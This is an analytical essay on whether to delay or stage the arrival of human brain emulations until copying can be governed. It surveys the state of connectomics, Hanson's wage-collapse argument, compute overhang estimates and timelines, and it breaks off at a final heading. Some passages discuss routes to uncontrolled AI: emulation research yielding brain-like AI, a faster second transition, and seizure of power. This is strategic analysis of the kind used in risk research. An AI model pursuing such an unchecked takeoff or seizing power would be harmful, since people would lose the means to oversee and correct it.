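# Delaying or staging the introduction of brain emulations until copying can be governed

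## What brain emulation is and why copying raises the question of timing

Whole brain emulation is the idea of reproducing a particular human brain in software. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to recover its wiring, model how its cells behave, and run the model on a computer, where it would think, remember and work as the scanned person would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other animal. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. The field is still tiny, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working on it directly, according to an estimate by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

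An emulation would be a file, and whoever holds a file can copy it. Each copy would start with the original's skills and memories, then diverge through its own experiences. A firm that wanted a thousand accountants could start a thousand copies of one good accountant, with no years of schooling. Some writers expect that, before any legislature could respond, copying would push wages down to the cost of running a copy and fill the economy with minds that few people today would want to be. This concern motivates the idea that society should delay emulation, or introduce it in stages, until copying can be governed. Whether that makes sense depends on how far off the technology is and how good the argument about wages is.

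### What an emulation needs, and where each part stands

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes. A model that matches the outputs by any means is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The web summary of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum standard for emulation, though a model that meets it may still resemble the original brain poorly. The model must cover at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a point that fires,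 and run at the timescale of firing.

Three inputs go into one: a detailed scan, a model of how neurons compute and change, and the computing power to run it.

Technicians scan a dead brain by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photographing each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a full diagram of the connections between neurons. Proofreading accounts for most of the cost. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by the physician Maximilian Schons, gives 20 to 30 minutes for proofreading a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging, with twenty microscopes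 running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for proofreading.

Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome might take $100 million and five years, though later in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions, so $100 million is probably a floor. He points to a gel that swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, tracing software from Google that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require cutting the cost per neuron to one cent, from roughly $100 for small animals today, and the images alone would fill more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes.

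Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to run a brain emulation. It contains the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Researchers have to get those by recording living neurons, and recording lags far behind scanning. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in a whole brain, in any species. The best attempt on the nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, recorded half of them while the worm was held still and less than a third when it could crawl. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons some 20 times a second. Recording a whole human brain would mean sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second.

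Schons expects that for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, researchers will have to infer the activity of neurons from their structure and molecular markers, a method he calls speculative. Current models also mostly omit learning and the chemicals that shift a brain's state. The lack of learning matters economically because an emulation that could not learn would not keep most jobs for long.

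Computing power is the input closest to being available. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory and about ten exaflops, or 10^19 operations a second. Schons converts this to about 20,000 graphics chips, which would determine the first copy's running cost. A mouse-scale model would need about 20. Moving data between chips is a tighter limit than arithmetic. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China used 14,000 chips to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of natural speed. The run tested only the hardware, because the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

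The table sets out where each animal stands, on the figures of Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | about 300 | about ten complete | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | images complete, proofreading under way | basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete, for both sexes | whole-brain model of feeding and grooming |
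| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre | patches of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | a slow hardware test with guessed wiring |

### The flies of 2026

Most of this year's news about brain emulation has come from the fruit fly. In March Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's co-founder spoke of a complete brain emulation, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something much more limited. The engineers connected a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 to a physics model of a fly's body built by others, and passed signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain control the steering,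 while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The virtual fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour, and hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing.

Two weeks later, researchers got a network with the wiring of a nematode worm to drive a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. A walking digital fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has the fly's wiring right, because the trained parts of the model can produce the walking whatever brain they are connected to.

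By September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* had presented a better map, the complete connectome of a male fly. Mineault notes that it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can now connect the brain to a body by the same route as in a real fly. Within days people had posted clips of the "fly" playing video games. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check never ran a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Google's researchers say that modelling the human brain remains out of reach, and that a proofread zebrafish map and part of the mouse brain come next.

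Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. His error bars add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts the pessimistic end in the 2090s, and the costs could be ten times higher. He doubts that AI will shorten these timelines by much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue. The Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, gave much the same dates in May 2026, but one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so its forecast adds little independent support. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but it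 has shown nothing that supports that schedule.

In his essay, Schons expects the first human models to be generic, combining data from many brains, and not to preserve any individual's memories and personality. This matters more for the economics than his dates do, because economists imagine copying trained adult workers, and a generic brain has no profession. Emulation would therefore affect the labour market some time after the first human-scale model runs, perhaps a long time after.

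### Why wages would fall to the cost of a copy

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out the consequences before most of the neuroscience existed. (He called emulations "uploads" then, and "ems" later.) He asks the reader to imagine an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. The argument then runs:

1. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy's life would be worth living, and it would be if a lawyer's wage covered some minimum standard of living.
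2. If the wage is well above that minimum, nobody even needs to make a gift of the hardware. The copy can borrow the price of its own computer, repay the loan out of earnings and still be glad to exist.
3. The copy competes with the lawyers already at work, and the wage drops a little. If it is still above her minimum, the same offer is still worth accepting.
4. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that any one capable emulated lawyer will accept. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their work, and a large share of those who remain are copies of one woman.

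A few emulations willing to be copied are enough to threaten workers in a trade, even if most refuse, provided that the willing ones do not collude and nobody stops them by force. Trades in which no emulation has yet trained are also at risk, because a copy can borrow against its future wage to learn the work.

Why hasn't this happened to human beings? Hanson assumes in a footnote that output is roughly a product of powers of labour and capital. Take the textbook version, with L workers and K machines:

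Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The wage, meaning the extra output from one more worker, is then proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). With the stock of machines fixed, eight times as many workers halve the wage, and a thousand times as many cut it to a tenth. If machines multiply as fast as workers do, the wage holds. Human wages have risen because people take a long time to raise and wealth has grown faster than the population. With copying, factories could produce workers as readily as any other equipment, and investors would keep buying them as long as a worker earned more than its hardware and power cost. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Matthew Barnett, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI workers that are not made from brain scans.

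In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities, once a thousand people have become competing emulations and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. He assumes competitive markets and light regulation, so this is a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes, which is the baseline an advocate of delay needs.

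Hanson doesn't regard the outcome as a disaster. Total wealth rises, and people with shares in firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. He thinks most emulations would be glad to be alive, and that their low pay need not mean hunger or pain. The losers are people who live on wages and own little, a large part of humanity. Governments could compensate them, but the order of events matters. Bostrom, in the paper discussed below, points out that a welfare scheme that guaranteed every emulation an income and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

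### How fast

Hanson's best-known claim is that the world economy might double every few weeks. His first reason is that once factories can make workers as well as equipment, growth is limited by how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, which he estimates from today's factories. His second is the historical record, in which farming grew faster than foraging and industry grew faster than farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy would double in under a month, and the whole era of emulations would last only a year or two of calendar time. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he said the changeover could take as little as five years once it began.

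A critic at Econlib (2016) replied that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. That seems right. Three eras are very few to extrapolate from, and the factory calculation leaves out other things that might slow construction, such as mines, power lines and planning permission. The wage argument doesn't depend on the growth estimate, but much of the urgency does. If a law takes two years to pass, an economy that doubles monthly will by then be almost 17 million times its original size, assuming it could keep growing that long, and the law will apply to conditions its drafters never saw. An economy that doubles yearly will be only four times its original size, and an ordinary parliament might just about cope. Anyone who expects monthly doubling therefore has to settle the rules before copying starts, but the reason to wait is weaker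 if doubling takes a year.

### Which minds would multiply

The worry is about who would be doing the work as well as how little they would be paid. In Hanson's 1994 account, the emulations willing to work for the least copy themselves the most, so their values soon become the common ones. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the best credit risks. Over many rounds of copying, he expects the lineages with the highest long-run return on investment to crowd out the rest. Frills that do not pay for themselves disappear, ending a short-lived copy comes to seem like forgetting an evening, and the wish to raise children becomes a poor investment.

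Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, sketches two cases of how bad this could get. In one, emulated minds save money by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives, until the economy is rich and complicated but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art vanish because "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" earns more. He calls the minds that keep such things eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing.

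The two cases need different technology. Hanson's book assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to rearrange beyond a few tweaks, in which case no market in modules would develop. The drudgery case needs only copying and competition, so it's the one that applies to the first years of emulation.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a signal of quality, as the peacock's tail has. Many such displays serve sexual selection, which copying makes irrelevant, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would use fewer resources than a display. Careful screening could not keep ruthless lineages out either, since some people alive now would gladly copy themselves without limit and give up their leisure to do it. The remaining option is to change the incentives through taxes, subsidies or bans. Any country that did so alone would lose ground to rivals that cared only about output, so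 Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could manage it, meaning a single decision-making power at the highest level, whether a world government or a stable alliance. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will go well, and he warns that a singleton might itself become a permanent tyranny.

### Delay, and three forms of it

Differential technology development is a general answer to problems like this one. Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. For emulation, the danger is large-scale copying, and the protection is whatever would let a government count copies, tax them and settle their legal standing. A ten-year delay would gain nothing if nobody built those protections in the meantime.

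Delay could take three broad forms. Slowing the research would make emulation arrive later. Licensing would allow a few first projects and forbid everyone else to make or run an emulation. A staged release would set a legal cap on the number of copies and raise it as particular rules are shown to work.

None of the technical authors cited above asks for slower research. Zanichelli and colleagues want more people and steadier funding, and they deliberately leave ethical and social questions out of their report. Hanson argued that worries like Bostrom's are, if anything, a reason for technologists to hurry, because computers would keep improving during a delay and make the later transition more sudden and more unequal. The closest thing to a case for delay is a footnote on outer space in Bostrom's 2004 paper, where he suggests that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it had the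 control technology to keep itself stable. Applied to copying, the same reasoning becomes the argument for delaying emulation, though Bostrom doesn't take that step.

Existing proposals for licensing are only fragments. Bostrom would let his singleton ban the creation of the most dangerous kinds of agent. Hanson expects families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so as to keep their price up. That would cap copying for the benefit of the family's members instead of the public. He also grants that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

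Hanson and Bostrom come closest to staged release when they write about tax. Hanson would rather see politicians tax emulations and copies than forbid them, with the proceeds going to those who lose out, and he accepts that wealth would then grow more slowly. Bostrom would tax the outsourcing of mental functions at whatever rate keeps eudaemonic minds thriving. A tax can slow copying by degrees, as a rising cap would, but neither Hanson nor Bostrom ties the rate to evidence that an institution is ready to govern copying.

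Neither Hanson nor Bostrom gives a complete plan in these works. They do not say what must be working before copying begins, who would grant permission, how many copies each stage would allow, or what a cautious country should do when a rival goes first. In the MIT interview, Hanson instead said that governments should be ready to create enough regulatory flexibility "to allow fast em development nearby".

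## Deciding whether to wait: what computing power and AI do in the meantime

Hanson prefers speed because computers keep improving while people wait. If emulation first works when computing is scarce, there will be only a handful of expensive copies, and an inspector could count them by visiting a few buildings. Twenty years later, the same software could be running as thousands or millions of copies within weeks of first working. Delay tends to increase the computing power already installed when emulation first works, which writers on the subject call the hardware overhang.

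### Why sooner might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether the technology has any predictable features that could make it catastrophic. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research succeeds. Sooner looks safer to them, because slower processors would make the effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people would then be among the first emulations. (They also expect more trouble if computing time is easy to steal.)

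Hanson took a similar view of computing in a 2011 blog post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*. He thinks civilisation is especially vulnerable to collapse, or to someone seizing power, during the transition to emulations. He expects the least disruption if computing power is the last input to mature, and the most if it is cell modelling (working out how each kind of neuron turns its inputs into outputs). So he would speed up cell modelling most, speed up scanning to a lesser degree, and he weakly favours delaying progress in computing.

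The two positions agree about computing but disagree about the order of scanning and modelling. If laboratories scan thousands of brains before anyone can make one run, thousands of different people can start running on the day somebody solves the modelling. Eckersley and Sandberg see that large founding population as an advantage of this order. Hanson considers this order the worst case, because the scans and computers are ready and a single missing piece of knowledge is holding everything back. I expect the number of available chips to determine which effect is larger. With few chips, a varied population makes it harder for one family of copies to dominate, but with many, the change comes too fast for the variety to help much.

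### How many copies a delay allows

Suppose, for illustration, that one copy needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor, and that the world's AI chips total 20 million H100-equivalents. If all of them ran emulations, they would support 20,000,000 / 20,000 = 1,000 copies on the first day. If emulations are instead introduced ten years later and computing power doubles every year, the total grows 2^10 = 1,024 times, and the first day could bring about a million copies.

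The illustration's starting figure is close to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated were in the world at the end of March 2026 (*Largest AI Data Center*). Its growth rate is too low. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled during 2025. The counts are estimates of chips sold or delivered, based on company accounts, analysts and press reports (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

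Starting from 20.2 million and keeping 20,000 chips per copy, the first-day ceiling after a delay works out as follows.

| Yearly growth in the chip stock | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (the illustration) | 32,000 copies | 1 million |
| 2.7-fold (low end of the estimate) | 145,000 | 21 million |
| 3.3-fold (central estimate) | 395,000 | 155 million |
| 4.1-fold (high end) | 1.2 million | 1.4 billion |

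The figures in the lower right of that table are not forecasts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the power draw of 15 million H100-equivalents as more than 10 gigawatts. Ten years of 3.3-fold growth, at the same power per unit, would need about 2,000 terawatts, roughly a hundred times humanity's current energy use from all sources. Chips will become more efficient, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave them using as much energy as everything else does today. If the recent trend lasts three more years and yearly doubling follows for seven, the ceiling is about 4.6 million copies, which is still several thousand times today's figure.

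The ceiling also assumes that every chip switches to emulation, but the chips are needed for other work. With 1% of the stock, ten copies could run today. Anyone who wanted to run more would have to outbid the companies that use the hardware for AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An overhang mostly in five companies' data centres is easier to monitor than one spread over millions of home computers.

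### What one copy would cost to run

The estimate of 20,000 chips depends more on memory than on speed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a human-scale model of one to three petabytes would need 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Pruning weak synapses might reduce that number, and modelling the lasting changes that come with learning would increase it. A range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is reasonable.

The arithmetic could require more chips than the memory if engineers did it naively. Ten exaflops would take about 150,000 H100s at the chip's ordinary speed of 67 trillion operations a second. Most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a simulation that takes 10,000 steps a second spends nearly all of them recalculating synapses where nothing has happened. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might need ten to fifty times less arithmetic, which would make memory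 the limit again. Nobody has shown this working across tens of thousands of chips.

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, running a copy costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At $40,000, near the middle of that range, a copy would cost about $350 million a year. The human contract lawyer in Hanson's example might bill $200 an hour. Her copy would cost 200 times that to run, so it could not earn enough to repay the loan on its hardware, and his wage argument fails at the first step.

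Emulations would start to compete with human workers once their cost fell about 200-fold. That takes between seven and eight halvings, or about 15 years if the price of computing halves every two years and 23 if it halves every three. An early arrival is attractive because a working emulation today would be a research instrument that a few governments and very rich companies could afford, and legislators would have a decade or more to watch it before it threatened anybody's wages.

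Compression could make emulations cheap much sooner than this schedule predicts. The estimate assumes a model that simulates every synapse, but the brain's useful work may need far less computing. If engineers could train a much smaller network to behave as the full emulation does, and it fitted on one chip, the cost would drop from $40,000 an hour to $2 without any improvement in hardware. Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour seems much easier than reproducing how their beliefs and memories change over a year, so a copy may no longer be faithful to the person by the time it is compressed enough to run cheaply. No one knows how far compression can go, and anyone who relies on a gradual start is assuming that it won't go far quickly.

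### Which input comes last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put dates and probabilities on all this. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each built from these draws:

- How fine-grained the simulation has to be. He centres this on detailed electrical modelling of neurons, and it fixes the computing power needed.
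- What the project can spend on computing, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely.
- How fast computing gets cheaper. He fits an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of past data, so progress always levels off eventually.
- When serious scanning research begins, at any point in the following 30 years, and how long it then takes, around ten years with a standard deviation of ten.
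- How long neuroscientists need to turn a scan into a working model. This clock starts with the scanning research, and the standard deviation is 30 years because he considers it the hardest part to estimate.

In the model, emulation arrives once the last of the inputs it needs is ready. Among the runs in which it arrives, it does so before 2040 in 2.4%, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half, and after 2080 in a quarter. In 20% of all runs, computing levels off before it is good enough for emulation.

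Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, but these shares depend heavily on the data and curve used. With a different historical dataset on computing, neuroscience comes last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in 32%, and the median date becomes 2059. With a plain exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one, hardware is nearly always last and the median date becomes 2115.

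How much warning people get depends on whether computing hardware, neuroscience or brain scanning is the last to be ready. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everybody will be able to see that emulating a human only takes more chips. The first copies in that case will cost between $1 million and $1 billion each. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough can come after decades without visible progress, when the public has stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains may become the templates for many copies.

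Sandberg measures how sudden the arrival of emulations would be by counting how many $1 million could run on the day the technology works, since he thinks a human-level emulation starts to compete with human workers at about that price. When neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met, the count is most often below 1,000, but in around a quarter of cases it reaches several billion. The most extreme counts come from scenarios in which people discover late that the brain is simpler than expected. He says it is unclear how plausible these scenarios are, and that the whole model is in many ways a combination of his own guesses.

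Developments since 2014 suggest that hardware won't be the last part of emulation to be ready. A rich company could already assemble 20,000 chips, while the methods for recording and modelling neurons are still far from ready. Under Sandberg's classification, this points towards a sudden start. The start would be less sudden than his model allows if, as Schons expects, a convincing mouse emulation comes about ten years or more before a human one. If emulation needs molecular detail, it will require orders of magnitude more computing power, and hardware will again be the bottleneck.

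AI could also change which input comes last. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to emulate humans before 2040 with unlimited funding, the plan's author, davidad, ranks the steps by how soon AI could speed them up. AI has already made tracing neurons in images much faster. Modelling the dynamics of a nervous system comes next, followed by cleverer microscopy and the engineering of the microscopes. He thinks the hardest step to automate is planning and running the manufacture of the machines, including handling breakdowns and spare parts. Sandberg, another participant, thinks AI assistants could automate much of the checking when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, but would struggle to work out what the researchers had overlooked.

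If that ranking is right, good AI would shrink the modelling problem faster than the scanning problem, and scanning would come last. Few people would then supply the templates. This order would be gentler than one ending in a modelling breakthrough in one respect, since scanning a human brain takes a large industrial effort, with thousands of microscopes, that people would notice.

### Slowing the scan and slowing the release

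All of this counts more against slowing brain scanning than against the other kind of delay. While scanning is slowed, nobody has an emulation, but the stock of chips keeps growing because spending on AI pays for it. When scanning finally succeeds, more copies can run on the first day than if it had succeeded sooner, and legislators will have learned only what they could work out in advance. If only scanning is slowed, cell modelling would also go on maturing, so the first few scans could be run immediately, and a great many copies might descend from a handful of people. That would worsen the selection problem described earlier, because those few people's values would have a head start on everyone else's.

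If release is slowed after emulation works, chips still accumulate, but courts, tax offices and employers can see what a small number of copies are like. Suppose a government caps copies at 100 for five years while the chip stock, at first enough to run 1,000, doubles each year. By the end the hardware could run 32,000. Because of this overhang, anyone who broke the rule could multiply the population 320-fold in days, compared with tenfold at the start. A hold on release therefore becomes riskier the longer it lasts, and a cap that rises with experience has an advantage over one that stays fixed and then disappears.

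People may not use the waiting time. In a 2011 post, Hanson mentions some who want delay so that society can think the matter over, and others who expect serious thinking to begin only when there is something visible to think about. He sees little benefit in delay or early publicity, though he holds that view weakly. In 2026, a few misleading videos about flies brought the field more attention than years of careful reports had, which supports him a little. A legal hold on a handful of real copies would make people think seriously about the issue, but a ban on microscopes would not.

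Slowing the growth of computing power would remove the overhang directly, and Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress is on balance bad when future generations are counted. But no emulation policy could slow that growth much, because the demand for chips comes from AI. A government willing to restrain the chip industry would do so for reasons that have little to do with emulation.

### Brain research as a route to AI

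Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of several routes to machine intelligence, and *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, lays out his reasoning. His first worry is that people trying to build an emulation may instead build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses what they have learned about how the brain computes but doesn't copy any particular person. He thinks this would probably be a bad result, because such an AI would have neither a human being's values nor the careful design that might make an artificial system safe.

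Bostrom then examines three supposed advantages of emulation over AI. First, people understand how human minds perform, but they know much less about how an edited emulation would behave, and designers could in principle build an AI to be understandable. Second, an emulation might inherit human values, but copying values could require more accuracy than copying useful skills, and humans are often not very nice. Third, the takeoff, the climb from human-level to far greater ability, might be slower. That would leave more time to react, but it would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerge, which he regards as a drawback. According to the guide's notes, the takeoff might not be slower at all, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

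Bostrom also considers what he calls a second transition, from emulations to AI. Some people in a world of emulations would still want to build AI, and they would think faster than today's researchers, so society would go through two dangerous changes in a row. The second might be milder, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when AI appeared, which would narrow the gap between the AI and those controlling it. A leading project might also extend its lead through emulation and then build AI undisturbed. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that adding a second makes the total risk unclear.

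In his view, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about human beings solving the problem of controlling AI, is relatively unworried by neuromorphic AI and rival powers, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway. That last expectation looks doubtful today.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an article on the forum LessWrong, presses the neuromorphic worry much harder. Its argument runs:

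1. A working human emulation has to get many things right, including fast electrical signalling, slow chemical change, learning and a large variety of cells. Some are far harder to capture than others.
2. Researchers will therefore capture some of them years before the rest. The results are partial emulations, which might be as modest as an accurate long-term model of one neuron.
3. AI developers are better equipped than neuroscientists to exploit whatever makes brains intelligent, and knowledge of that kind spreads.
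4. So the research makes things worse until it completely succeeds. The author puts the harmful stretch at anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems solved, and thinks a project will most likely stop somewhere inside it.

The author would welcome a finished emulation, because a roughly human mind might help contain dangerous AI, but worries about the work needed to build one. The author thinks it implausible that a project of that size could stay secret until the end. Copying the brain without understanding it would not solve the problem, because any team with a real chance of success would have to test small models on the way, and a method that copies a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one. Filling the gaps in the biology with machine learning undermines the reason for wanting an emulation. Training rewards whatever works, so the result may act like a person for half a minute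 and then drift towards something that learns in an inhuman way.

At a 2019 workshop, however, Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, concluded that emulation research may not help AI much (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). Emulators need to reproduce how neurons behave at a low level, which they can do without learning the algorithms the neurons carry out. The LessWrong author grants that brain science has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little brain science has achieved. Replying to a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the author is also unsure whether connectomics alone would help AI developers, but is much more confident that any project that reached a human emulation would have produced something dangerous first.

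That makes the objection strongest against research on how neurons learn and weakest against scanning. Hanson, however, advised speeding up cell modelling most of all. People who mainly fear a sudden arrival of emulations would therefore have opposite research funding priorities from people who mainly fear AI.

### The case for getting emulation first

Anna Salamon took the other side, with reservations, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person. Salamon starts from the premise that most possible goals for such a system would be fatal to humans, and that designing one with acceptable goals is like threading a needle. An emulation is more familiar because it begins with a human's values.

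She doesn't think a world of emulations could last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones, people would edit and select copies, and competition might erode human values. But she thinks passing through emulation would probably make a good outcome more likely, partly because of lead time. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a leading project had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a person, a four-year lead would give them four thousand years of thinking time to spend on safety. Emulations would also speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they studied would not keep getting faster relative to them. And a project could test one person's copy repeatedly from the same saved state before trusting it with a job, though she notes that moral objections might rule this out.

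The thousandfold speed-up isn't feasible on the hardware described above. A detailed simulation advances in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second, but a single message between machines in a data centre takes about ten times that long. With the brain spread over 20,000 chips, a speed-up of perhaps five is more realistic. A four-year lead would then give twenty years of thinking, which is still worth having but is a much weaker argument.

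Salamon's lead time depends on fast, plentiful hardware being available when emulation arrives, which is the overhang Eckersley and Sandberg would like to avoid. The later emulation arrives, the greater the advantage to its makers and the more sudden the change for everyone else.

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. She said that hardware is hard to influence, imaging can be automated, and computational neuroscience is the likely bottleneck, so extra money would go there. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and she did not claim to know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

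### If AI arrives first and does the work more cheaply

Hanson long assumed that emulations would come before human-level AI built by ordinary methods. In *Researcher returns diminish* he wrote that this would hold even if emulations took centuries, because at past rates of progress AI would take centuries too. Recent progress in AI has made it very hard to believe that AI will take that long. Many people who follow both fields now expect human-level AI well before emulations, and conclude that emulations will never compete with it for ordinary work.

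The claim that AI will come before emulation looks sound, though not certain. Even on Schons's optimistic dates, emulation would come first only if AI stalled for twenty years or more, or if governments held AI back while brain research continued. Davidad's plan might achieve emulation before 2040, but it requires unlimited funding. He gives a 70% chance that the proteins in neurons' membranes will block the plan, since his method has to label many kinds of them throughout the brain.

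Powerful AI would not produce an emulation overnight either. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can test a model of how they change. A sensible team would then emulate a mouse and check its behaviour before cutting up a human brain, and the human tissue still needs weeks of chemical treatment and imaging. These steps mostly have to happen one after another, so a year looks like an optimistic total and several years seems more likely.

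At current prices, the cost argument against emulations is strong. The 20,000 chips that run one person could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a large AI model, if each instance takes 8 to 16 chips. Evolution built the brain under constraints that engineers don't share, and an emulation has to include the parts that control digestion and balance as well as the parts used to draft contracts. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds research on AI risk, compared the hope of keeping up with AI through emulation to trying to keep horses competitive with cars. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, called emulation a terrible way to build self-improving AI.

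Compression is the weak point of this argument too. A heavily compressed emulation might cost little more than an AI, though AI would also be cheaper by then. Emulations would also keep an advantage wherever the buyer wants a particular person, as when a founder wants to go on running a company or a family wants a grandmother back. But those markets would hardly determine the wages of lawyers in general.

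If AI comes first, most of the wage argument for delaying emulation disappears. AI workers would already have pushed wages towards their own running cost, by the mechanism Barnett describes, so delaying emulation would not protect wages. The partial-emulation argument also weakens, because developers whose AI already exceeds human ability have less to learn from studying neurons.

Three reasons for caution remain. First, an emulation would presumably be able to suffer, and a government that wants to interrogate a copy of a prisoner could afford $40,000 an hour. Second, copies would raise questions about votes and property that AI workers need not raise, since each copy could claim to be a citizen or an heir. Third, if advanced AI later finishes the brain research in a few years, emulation will arrive when the stock of chips is at its largest and AI is already changing much else, leaving legislators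 little time to deal with it. These are reasons to have rules ready, but they give little support to slowing neuroscientists now.

The older case for delay holds again if governments agree to stop AI short of human level and keep that agreement. Emulation would then be the main remaining way to multiply skilled minds, and Hanson's wage argument would apply in full.

### What waiting costs people now alive

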